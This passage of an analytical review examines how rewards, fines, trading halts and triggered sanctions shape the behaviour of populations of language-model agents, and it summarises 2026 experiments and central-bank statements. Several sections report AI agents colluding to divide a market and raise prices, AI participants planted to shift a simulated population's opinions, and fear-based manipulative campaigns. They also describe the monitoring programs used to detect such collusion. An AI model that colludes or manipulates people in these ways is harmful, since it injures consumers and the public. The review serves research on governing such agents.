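The tax does little to stop selling in a crash. An investor who expects prices to fall another 5% will not keep shares to avoid a 0.2% charge, even where the seller has to pay it. In France the buyer pays, and buyers are already scarce in a crash. The tax would need to be many times higher to restrain panic selling, and that would badly damage ordinary trading. A tax that rose only in a crash would avoid this damage, but it would be a state-triggered intervention, and traders could rush to sell before the higher rate began.

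### What changes when the traders are AI agents?

So far, few AI agents trade on their own authority. Surveys of AI agent use give different figures mainly because they count different things. Seers (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using AI agents. In a global survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, over half were experimenting with them, but only about 21% had got beyond the pilot stage.

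DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a more detailed survey of British firms, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the questions on agents, 80% used them to support human decisions, and 46% let them take actions within fixed rules. Only 2%, or about two firms, gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to in the following year.

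There is therefore hardly any direct evidence of how markets behave when AI agents do much of the trading. Regulators rely on simulations and what they know of older trading programs.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI agents in trading in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She observed that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers, they could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She raised, as a research question and not a proposal, the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asked whether developers could build public policy aims into the agents' own objectives.

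The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to study what makes agents in simulated markets herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had told Parliament in April that it was testing for herding, and rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

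If AI agents respond alike, the magnet effect could become stronger or weaker. In the example of the funds, the market stays open if every fund expects the others to wait, and closes if every fund expects a rush. Human managers would probably have a range of expectations. If most funds used the same AI model, their agents might all expect the same thing, and nearly the whole market would wait or rush together. A regulator could not tell in advance which would happen, and a small change to the model might switch the market from waiting to rushing or the reverse.

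A kill switch for AI agents would also need information that a trading halt does not. Today's halts respond to the price and stop everyone. To switch off only the faulty agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from AI agents and which of those agents had gone wrong. Switching off the faulty agents could make a crash worse if many of the buyers were by then AI agents. A halt on all trading avoids that problem because it stops both buying and selling, but it also shuts out traders whose systems are working properly.

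In November, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could threaten market liquidity, collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The two statements are compatible, since the later one concerns what agents could do.

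Hall had already discussed collusion in the 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). A trading halt does not protect against collusion, because agents that jointly keep their prices too high may produce an unusually steady market, in which the price never reaches a trigger.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting ones. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It is also concerned that agents could move customers' deposits very quickly. A halt in share trading would not stop this, because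 deposits move outside the stock exchange, and a pause on withdrawals could give depositors the same reason to rush as the funds had.

The CFTC, the American regulator of futures such as the E-mini, put autonomous agents on the agenda of a public forum on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), published before the forum, reported that the panel would discuss a more basic question, whether and how existing rules apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, and that the agenda proposed no new rule. The market-wide halts and price bands already cover orders from AI agents, because they apply regardless of who or what placed an order.

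## Do populations of language-model agents respond gradually or in jumps?

Populations of language-model agents can respond gradually or in jumps, and some hardly respond at all. In one experiment, 20 agents running on the same model all gathered at a new position once the payment for it was large enough. In another, most models paid the same amount into a common fund whether the risk they faced was 10% or 90%.

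Whether agents respond gradually or in jumps affects when it is worth acting. Suppose the platform pays a standing reward to honest agents. In the imitation model with β = 0.1, increasing the reward from 0.5 to 0.7 units raises long-run cooperation from 0.6% to 4%, and increasing it from 0.9 to 1.1 raises cooperation from 23% to 69%. Each increase has some effect, so the platform can start with a small reward and adjust it. Now suppose that each agent always takes the better of its two options. Honesty costs an agent 1 unit, so rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have no effect, while 1.1 makes every agent honest. Acting early with a weak incentive is then pointless. A weak reward at least costs the platform nothing, because nobody earns it, but a weak fine falls on every defector without changing what any of them does.

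### Twenty agents between two rewards

The most direct test is a pre-registered experiment, whose predictions and decision rules were public before the runs began. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, placed 20 agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a line of 16 positions numbered 0 to 15. The agents repeatedly chose positions over 18 rounds. One reward drew them towards position 12, where it was worth 12g, and fell by g for each step away, reaching zero at position 0. A control bonus γ, available only at position 0, drew them the other way. Agents also earned a bonus of 1 for sharing a position with neighbours.

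Position 0 represents the behaviour that an outside party wants, and γ is the standing incentive for it. Each agent saw the payouts and its neighbours' positions. Qian shuffled the position labels separately for each agent, so a shared preference for a label could not make the agents converge on the same position.

The theory under test predicted a gradual response, with the population's average distance from position 0 proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stayed the same, tripling the bonus would cut the distance to a third. Qian tested three values of g and three of γ, with eight runs of each combination. The next table gives the average position over the last 12 rounds.

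| Control bonus γ | Peak reward 12g = 3 | Peak reward 12g = 8.4 | Peak reward 12g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

In the three conditions where the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of every run. In the other six conditions, most runs ended at or near the peak. With a peak reward of 8.4, raising the bonus from 2 to 6 lowered the average position by about a tenth, and raising it from 6 to 18 lowered the average to 0.

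Formally, the test could not decide whether the gradual law is true, because the law applies only if the agents stay spread out, and they bunched together in every run. Qian had required a V of at least 5.31, a quarter of the value that evenly scattered agents would give. The highest V in any of the 72 runs was 4.85, and the median was zero.

Qian places the jump at γ = 12g, the point at which a lone agent comparing the two positions would switch. The data fit this value but do not locate the jump precisely. The outcome changes completely somewhere between a bonus of about 77% and one of 200% of the peak reward, and no one has yet tested bonuses in that range.

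### The same conditions with different endings

In three of the nine conditions the bonus was between 67% and 75% of the peak reward, and one of the eight runs in each ended near position 0. With γ = 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, the eight runs ended at average positions of 10.0, 13.0, 13.0, 12.0, 14.6, 0.3, 10.0 and 12.0. One population moved almost all the way to 0 while the others stayed near the peak, but the overall average of 10.6 looks like a modest improvement on 12. A regulator that averaged over many platforms could therefore see a gradual response even though each platform jumped.

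Qian attributes these differences to chance early in the run, but the starting set-up probably matters too. The sixth run ended near position 0 in all three conditions, while the first settled near position 10 and the fifth near 14.6 across conditions. Each run number presumably used the same random set-up throughout. The set-up cannot explain everything, though, because the sixth run went to position 12 when Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5.

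The groups that settled away from the peak are a reason not to assume that these agents are fully rational. Qian attributes these groups to the bonus for sharing a position, which can hold a group together when moving one step closer to the peak gains less than 1 unit. This explanation works for the two smaller values of g, but groups also stayed at about 10 and 14.6 when g was 2 and each step gained 2 units. Either the sharing bonus added up over several neighbours, or the agents stuck together more than their payoffs justified.

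If both outcomes can hold at the same bonus, temporarily raising the bonus could be valuable. The outside party might pay 18 until the agents had moved to position 0 and then pay 6 to keep them there. We can't tell from Qian's experiment whether this would work, because the incentives stayed fixed within each run. No run tested a trigger or removed a bonus that had succeeded.

### A small change in the bonus and a large one in its rival

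Qian also varied each incentive by 0.5, starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7. Raising the bonus γ to 6.5 did not help, and all eight runs ended near the peak. Lowering g to 0.2 moved all eight runs to exactly position 0. Qian labels this comparison exploratory. Its formal result is "inconclusive" because the pre-registered rule for judging it relied on a noise estimate from conditions in which the agents stayed spread out, and there were no such conditions.

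The two changes also differ greatly in size. Lowering g by 0.5 cut the peak reward by 6 units, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose by only half a unit. The comparison supports the point that a small increase can achieve nothing if it leaves the bonus below the boundary, but it does not show that weakening a rival reward works better than adding a bonus. To show that, Qian would have had to raise the bonus by 6 as well, to 12, which is in the untested range.

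Knowing where the boundary lies could save an outside party that funds the bonus a lot of money. With a peak reward of 8.4, a bonus of 18 brought all 20 agents to position 0, which would cost that party 360 units a round. If the boundary is at 8.4, a bonus of 9 would also bring all 20 there, for 180 units a round. A bonus of 6 would usually cost almost nothing, because hardly any agents would be at position 0 to collect it.

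These results all come from one model family, with 20 agents and short runs. In an earlier test of the same design, Qian used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its agents stayed scattered over the whole line in all nine conditions. A population that is too weak to read the incentives responds neither gradually nor in jumps.

### Two sources of a jump

A population can jump because its members all switch at the same incentive level, or because each member responds gradually and they reinforce one another. In the first case, the outcome depends on the size of the incentive, and the agents will probably switch back when it ends. In the second, there can be a tipping point, so a temporary intervention may be enough to produce a lasting change.

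Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured the first kind of switching in a game for two agents. An agent could keep a small reward for itself or pay to uncover a danger that threatened its partner. Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour, so the point at which paying broke even was known exactly. Three of the five models tested in this way switched close to it:

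| Model | Paid when it lost 0.05 by paying | Paid at break-even | Paid when it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

A Fermi curve through the last two figures for Nemotron-3 Ultra would need a β of about 190, whereas the platform's trigger at 49 cooperators saved money only when β was below about 0.04. The two values are not strictly comparable, because Malenfant's agents weighed their own options instead of copying others, but the first is several thousand times the second.

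The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Some of its stated reasons put the partner's safety first. Even Opus 4.8 behaved less simply than the table suggests. It paid in 46% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, but in only 15% of those closest to break-even, so it must have paid more often when it stood to lose more. Qian's game gave Opus 4.8 no partner to protect, which may be one reason it followed the payoffs so closely there.

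The switch was also less sharp when the agents had to do the whole job, including passing on warnings and acting on those from others. As the cost of uncovering the danger rose from 0.15 to 0.30 and then 0.40, the share of agents running on Sol that paid it fell from 99% to 70% to 4%. A platform that tested its agents on only part of the job would therefore expect a more sudden change than it would see in practice.

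The second kind of jump appears in group discussions. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, had groups of 32 agents decide over eight rounds whether a claim was true, with each agent reading a few of the others' messages. A single agent responded gradually, along a curve shaped like the Fermi function. But groups running on the model qwen3:8b could end up agreeing that the claim was true or agreeing that it was false, depending on how many agents started on each side. Using only measurements of single agents, Fukushima correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions and the tipping points to within 4 percentage points on average.

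The same method failed for a different model of similar size, llama3.1:8b. Fukushima predicted that the correct side would win from any start if agents read few enough messages, but it won only 28% to 45% of the time even when 24 of the 32 agents started out correct. The error came from the agents' initial leaning, which Fukushima had measured on other claims; the measured influence of each message was correct. These groups tended to affirm whatever a claim stated, so rewriting a false claim as its denial reversed the result. When Fukushima used the agents' leaning on each tested claim, the calculation reproduced most of the outcomes. No agent earned anything in this study, so it provides better evidence about tipping points than about incentives.

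Larger populations may be easier to predict. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 language-model agents. It reports that as the population grows, the outcome becomes less random and the required minority approaches the size calculated for an infinite population.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

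A population can also look cooperative while barely responding to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games with groups of six agents, using five commercial models. Each agent started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, there was a known risk that everyone would lose whatever they had left. A group maximises its average earnings by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units, or 20 per agent, when it is above 50%. Agents with that goal would therefore jump from contributing 0 to 20 each as the risk passed 50%.

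In four of the five models, contributions neither jumped nor changed gradually with risk once the risk was above zero. In groups made up of copies of one model, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, and their average differed by at most 0.2 units between low and high risks. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than the target required. Great caution could explain why contributions stayed flat when there was some risk, but every model except Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could help nobody.

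The wording of the instructions affected contributions more than the risk did. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final cash mattered, Haiku's average contribution at zero risk fell from about 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4. Even with this instruction, only Luna contributed little at a risk of 10% and the full 20 units at 90%. In separate questions, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly identified which choice paid more at each risk, but their play hardly changed, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

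This is a problem for a policy that relies on agents fearing a collective loss. A rule that halts all deals if too few agents are honest creates a similar threat. In theory, agents should respond to how likely or costly the halt is, but most of these models would apparently behave the same way whether the threat was serious or trivial. They did respond to their partners' behaviour. When the partners followed fixed rules, their behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the models, while the risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%.

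A steady average can also hide a sudden failure. Agents running on Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. One Qwen agent playing with five Gemini agents was enough to make 19 of 30 groups fail, although all-Gemini groups never failed. A trigger based on contributions would not have fired until it was too late to act.

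### Punishment that lowers contributions

Fines would be a natural remedy, but they reduced cooperation in one experiment with language-model agents. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated a well-known experiment with groups of four agents running on Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put some in a common pot. In one version, agents could then spend a token to remove three from another agent. This option lowered contributions in the final round at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas among people it raises them by about 12.

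Part of the explanation may be that models of three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people tend to, but its contributions still fell slightly. The amount of punishment is uncertain, because Teo's software recorded a zero for any answer it could not read.

This experiment shows that we can't assume an institution will work on agents because it works on people. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' contributions rose slightly on average, so the agents did not show the decline that punishment is supposed to stop. A platform's fine might still work, because a platform could make sure that only defectors paid, whereas the agents in this experiment chose whom to punish. These models are also small and much less capable than the ones Qian and Malenfant tested.

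### A critical number that depends on who is listening

The outside party could also try to change a population by adding participants of its own. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat this mainly as a danger in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They simulated 200 social media users discussing abortion, using a language model they do not name, and added AI participants who argued against the majority. Adding five or 20 had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did, and the effect grew with 80 and 160. With 80, opponents of abortion made up 20% of the users after 50 rounds, compared with 7.5% without the AI participants.

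This population had a threshold but did not jump. Below some number of AI participants nothing happened, and above it opinions shifted gradually while the majority kept its position. The threshold was not a fixed share of the population. In a separate test with 50 users, a single AI participant whose posts everyone saw raised the share of opponents from 10% to 43%, even though one AI participant for every ten users had no effect in the larger group. Exposure seems to matter more than the number of AI participants.

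The timing of withdrawal also mattered. When He and colleagues withdrew the 80 participants after ten rounds, opinions soon returned to where they would have been without them. Withdrawing them after 30 rounds left a shift of 5.5 percentage points. A temporary intervention therefore seems able to have a lasting effect, but this result comes from one topic, and effects varied widely between topics. The same 80 participants raised the opposing share by 33 points in a discussion of capitalism and by half a point in one about feminism.

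### What becomes of a calculated threshold

The imitation models assume that agents copy others who earn more, but language-model agents show little sign of doing this. In games where agents have to agree on a name, they propose the majority name in their memory, and *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) finds that larger models follow the majority more strongly. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Han and colleagues found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

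Copying describes the people who choose the agents better than it describes the agents themselves. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the Fermi rule to users who adopt the model and general instructions of more successful peers. Huynh and colleagues made a similar calculation with the earnings from their games. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid the least. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini, which paid exactly its share, when the risk was moderate or high. The theory may therefore describe how the mix of models changes over weeks or months, but a β estimated from operators doesn't measure how their agents will react to a reward the same day.

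The assumption that agents change gradually, one at a time, can also fail badly. Agents that share a model are likely to have similar switching points, whereas the nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried settled at very different levels of cooperation. Suppose all 100 of the platform's agents are honest when the last announced reward is above 1 unit and defect otherwise. The platform uses the gradual reward that tolerated delays well in theory, which falls from 2 units to zero as cooperation spreads. At 30% cooperation the reward is 1.4 units, so every agent becomes honest. The reward then drops to zero, every agent defects, and the reward returns to 2 units. Cooperation keeps swinging between 0% and 100%, whereas in the replicator equation it settled at 50%.

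The exact threshold matters little for agents like these. In the imitation model, a reward of 5 given only while there are up to 30 cooperators produces the same long-run cooperation as a reward of 2 given up to 75. Agents that all switch to cooperating when the reward reaches 1 unit would pass either threshold in a single step, lose the reward and go back to defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standing reward slightly above 1 would work better than either of these schemes. No threshold would help with agents that ignore the stakes, as most did in the collective-risk game.

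Two parts of the theory are better supported. Some capable models follow payoffs closely when the choice is simple and clearly explained. Some populations of language-model agents also have tipping points, which measurements of single agents can predict. But Fukushima's failed prediction shows that those measurements have to use the same task and wording as the population's. How a platform reports the population state can also affect how agents respond. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), GPT agents synchronized when they received a summary of what the others were doing but not a histogram, while Claude agents did the opposite when the connection between them was stronger.

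An outside party should therefore treat a calculated threshold as a first guess and test it on the models the agents actually use, with incentives both above and below the threshold. It would have to repeat the test whenever many operators changed models. This need not be expensive, since Qian's model calls cost about $139 in total.

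## Has state-triggered intervention worked on language-model agents?

State-triggered sanctions have sharply reduced one form of collusion between language-model agents, but it is not clear that the trigger was the reason. In the clearest test, public data from a simulated market triggered the sanctions. They reduced collusion much more than a written prohibition did, but the experiment did not compare them with a fine or tax that applied all the time. Two other studies address the question less directly. One varied how often a supervisor intervened, and the other let a model read the state of a population and design interventions for it.

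### A market that two firms can divide

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, have language-model agents run two competing firms in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and prices depend on total output. Each firm can make two products, A and B, up to a combined 100 units a round. Each agent sees recent prices, quantities and profits and keeps notes for itself, but cannot message the other agent.

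The set-up follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can each make products A and B. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total number of units of it that the two firms make. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. In this game, a regulator wants to prevent the agents from cooperating.

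Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure market division in two ways:

- **Concentration** is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. It is 0.54 under competition in this example and 1 when one firm makes everything.
- **Specialisation** is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0.27 under competition and 1 when the firm makes only one product.

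They then calculate how far each measure exceeds its competitive level and assign the market to a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A market is in tier 4 if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above its competitive level or specialisation is more than 150% above its own. Under complete division, concentration is 86% above its competitive level and specialisation is 267% above.

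A high tier does not always mean that customers pay more. In the 2024 experiment, agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The tier definitions class this as severe collusion, yet each product would sell for $57.50, less than under competition. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a related objection to most evidence of collusion between learning agents. Prices or quantities alone cannot show collusion, because it depends on how each firm would react if the other stopped colluding.

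### The ladder of sanctions

One group of firms faced no policy. Another group's instructions banned collusion and market division and stated that the firms might be monitored, but set no penalty. The third group faced escalating sanctions, somewhat like the graduated responses that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets.

A simple program with no language model in it checked the public data for signs of coordination, including high concentration, high specialisation and quantities that moved together. The first detection led to a warning. If the signs persisted, the firm paid a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, which could rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. Two rounds of recovery earned a firm a credit that lowered its fine by one step. Every round, each agent received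 a notice with its own status, its rival's status and how to recover, chiefly by making both products.

The reasoning behind the ladder is a deterrence condition:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. In the example above, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444, or $356. A 35% fine takes $630 from a firm that earns $1,800, so the probability of a fine has to be at least 57%. The required probability falls to 26% with a 75% fine ($1,350) and to 20% with a 100% fine.

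The condition compares a profit per round with a loss per sanction, so the probability must be the chance of a sanction in each round. If the firms divide the market for four rounds before being fined, each has already gained $1,424, and a single fine of $630 does not make that unprofitable. Competitive firms must also be safe from fines. If they are fined with probability q, the deterrent to collusion is roughly (p − q)S, because a firm that expects a fine either way has little reason to compete.

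A fine set as a share of profit also works indirectly. Losing 35% of its profit does not change which quantities earn a firm the most in that round, so the fine gives the firm a reason to change only if it looks ahead and cares about leaving the fined state. This matters for any comparison with a standing policy, since a permanent 35% tax on all profits would give the firms no reason to stop dividing the market.

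### What the sanctions achieved

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each policy 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the model combinations paired two copies of the same model, and the rest paired two different models.

| | No policy | Written prohibition | Ladder of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
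| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ladder lowered the mean tier in all six model combinations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Two copies of Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it (the mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4), while two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more (it rose from 2.9 to 3.6).

The program regularly penalized firms rather than deterring them by threat alone. It acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The 16% drop in profit therefore probably reflects both less collusion and the fines themselves.

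The experiment shows that enforcement worked better than instruction. It cannot show that a trigger works better than a standing incentive, because no group faced sanctions or taxes at all times. The ladder also differed from the prohibition in its notices as well as its fines. The notices gave the agents regular feedback and directions on what to do instead, and no group received them without the fines.

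Adding a standing fine to this market might not settle the question, because with only two firms, each firm's output is half of the population state. A standing fine on any firm that specialises would apply in nearly the same rounds as a triggered fine on a divided market. To separate their effects, an experiment needs enough agents that one can behave badly while the population as a whole is doing well.

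### Related tests of fines and permanent rules

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence that fines can work without explanatory notices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in a market. A penalty grew when the average price over the last 25 periods rose past a threshold, but the agents saw only their reduced profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price was 0.57 without a policy, 0.24 with a written warning and 0.08 with the penalty. Each figure comes from only seven runs, all with instructions that tended to produce high prices.

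Garra tested a permanent change to the market, but not a constant penalty. Adding a third seller, which chose its price at random from a range around the old competitive level, lowered the average price to 1.33, compared with 1.51 under the penalty. But an extra seller would lower prices in almost any market, so we can learn little about timing from this result.

The size of a sanction can matter more than when it applies. In a similar pricing game, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines imposed by a language model had only a minor effect and did not always reduce collusion. The fines were generally a few percent of profits. In the Cournot example, a fine of 3% of profits would cost a colluding firm $54, far less than the $356 the firm gains, so the fine would fail the deterrence condition even if detection were certain.

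Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested the ladder in a larger market, where 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Agents could cheat by keeping what they received and delivering nothing in return. The ladder responded to each agent's own record, such as whether it had cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades. It was a standing incentive because it did not depend on the state of the population.

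With the ladder, honest agents earned an average of 1,288 units over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to one another. The two markets did equally well in the first 50 rounds, and all of the difference appeared after Ng and Shen began to add agents programmed to cheat. Honest agents earned more still, 1,556 units, with an optional mediator that guaranteed delivery. The mediator was free and available in every round, and it made cheating impossible whenever both sides used it. Preventing cheating seems to have worked better here than punishing it, but Ng and Shen ran each policy only once.

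*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) comes closer to comparing a standing incentive with a state-triggered intervention. It tested a permanent tax on transactions and a circuit breaker that froze an agent once its interactions became too harmful. Most of the agents followed fixed scripts, which limited what either policy could change. Strict rules cut total welfare by more than 40% without making interactions safer, and the circuit breaker worked well only when its threshold was carefully chosen. Because the study varied the two policies separately, it does not show which would achieve more for the same cost.

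### How often should a supervisor step in?

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the frequency of intervention directly. Their agents work as a team and have no conflicting interests. A planner splits a question into parts, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier checks their findings, and a summariser writes the answer. A supervising agent watches each handoff between agents and can let the work pass, attach a note or send it back. It changes the information and instructions that agents receive, but not their payoffs.

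The supervisor first quickly judges how much the current handoff matters, and acts if its rating reaches a threshold. Shen and colleagues could make it act more or less often by moving this threshold. They compared a supervisor that had no special training with one that had learned from the results of its interventions. Without a supervisor, the answers scored an average of 42.5 out of 100 for how closely they matched the correct ones.

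| Supervisor | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.2 | |
| Untrained, acting on about 25% of turns | 3.4 | 13.5 | −1.04 |
| Untrained, acting at every handoff | 10.2 | 24.1 | −7.14 |
| Trained, acting on about 25% of turns | 2.7 | 10.4 | +3.90 |
| Trained, acting at every handoff | 6.0 | 11.9 | +5.34 |

When the supervisor was untrained, intervening more often did more damage. Each rejection led to another attempt and another handoff, so the team took more than two and a half times as many turns and gave worse answers. Intervening more often helped when the supervisor was trained, but with diminishing returns. The gain was about 1.5 points per intervention at the lower frequency, and each further intervention added only about 0.4.

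The supervisor did most of its harm on questions the team could already answer fairly well. On Natural Questions, a set of simple factual queries, the untrained supervisor cut the score from 48.7 to 28.6 when it acted at every handoff. Even the trained supervisor lowered it to about 45, at either frequency. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several steps, the trained supervisor raised the score from 38.8 to 56.9. A supervisor that could recognise the easier questions and not intervene on them would therefore do better than either version.

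The training method may explain why the quick judgement did not learn when intervening would help. Shen and colleagues restarted the team from the same point with and without an intervention and compared the results. The quick judgement learned to pick out moments when intervening changed the result a lot, for better or worse. Only the part that writes the notes learned to make that change an improvement.

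Untrained models judge these moments badly. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) finds that language models step in much more often and much earlier than people do when helping a student. People may not provide a reliable standard either. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same rules to mark where someone should intervene in an agent's work, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Learning from results, as Shen and colleagues did, avoids the need for such a standard.

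The experiment still does not isolate the effect of timing, because at the lower frequency the supervisor both acted at moments it had judged important and acted less than half as often. A larger gain per intervention at the lower frequency could mean that the supervisor chose its moments well, or that several notes on the same task tend to repeat one another. A comparison with a supervisor that acted equally often but at random moments would have separated the two explanations.

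### Persuasion designed from the population state

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), the language model is the outside party, and the 80 agents in the population are not language models. Llama-3.3-70B receives a summary of the population state, including the agents' average willingness to cooperate, and designs a campaign of persuasive messages. A formula sets each agent's probability of cooperating, which rises with its willingness to cooperate and its exposure to the messages.

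The model intervened on a fixed schedule, every ten steps, whatever the state was. It could have used the state to decide what to send, but it always proposed a moral appeal based on facts, so the state seems to have had little influence on the content either.

At each intervention, a program chose among six campaigns, many of which de Curtò and de Zarzà had deliberately made manipulative. They compared three ways of choosing. The first was unrestricted and selected only for the largest increase in cooperation. The second had to reject frightening, misleading or very intense messages. The third applied the same restrictions, favored gentler messages among those left, and reduced the agents' exposure to them.

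| | Unrestricted | Banned messages only | Bans and gentler messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Autonomy score | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Fairness score | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Combined score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The unrestricted program chose fear-based messages aimed at the best-connected agents in all ten interventions. It achieved the most cooperation but had the lowest combined score, which multiplies cooperation by autonomy, fairness and integrity, a measure of honesty. The strictest method protected the other three but achieved about ten percentage points less cooperation. Its combined score was only slightly higher than that of the simple bans, and the difference was not statistically significant over five repetitions.

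The agents' losses follow largely from how the scores are defined. The autonomy score is 1 minus 0.18 times the average of exposure multiplied by susceptibility, so a program that exposes agents to more messages must score lower. The result shows how a regulator could include such losses in its objective, but it does not measure how much autonomy real agents or people would lose.

The campaign's effect on cooperation is also uncertain. Cooperation started at about 65% in every population and rose by 12 percentage points under the strictest method. According to the formula, the agents' final exposure to messages directly accounts for only one or two of those points, so the rest must have come from a greater willingness to cooperate. Because every population received messages, there is no way to tell how much of that greater willingness the campaign caused.

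### The missing experiment

A fair test would give the same language-model agents the same tasks and vary only when the incentive applies. Twenty agents would probably be enough to separate one agent's behaviour from the state of the population. Each run would use a new group, under one of four policies:

1. no incentive
2. a standing reward, paid in every round
3. a triggered reward, paid only when the last count of cooperators was below a threshold
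4. a replayed reward, paid in the same rounds as in an earlier triggered run, whatever the new group is doing.

The replayed reward is the most important addition. If a triggered run paid in rounds 1 to 12 and 31 to 35, a new group would receive the same reward in those 17 rounds. Responding to the current state helps if the triggered groups do better than the replay groups for the same money, but if both do equally well, a fixed timetable would have been enough.

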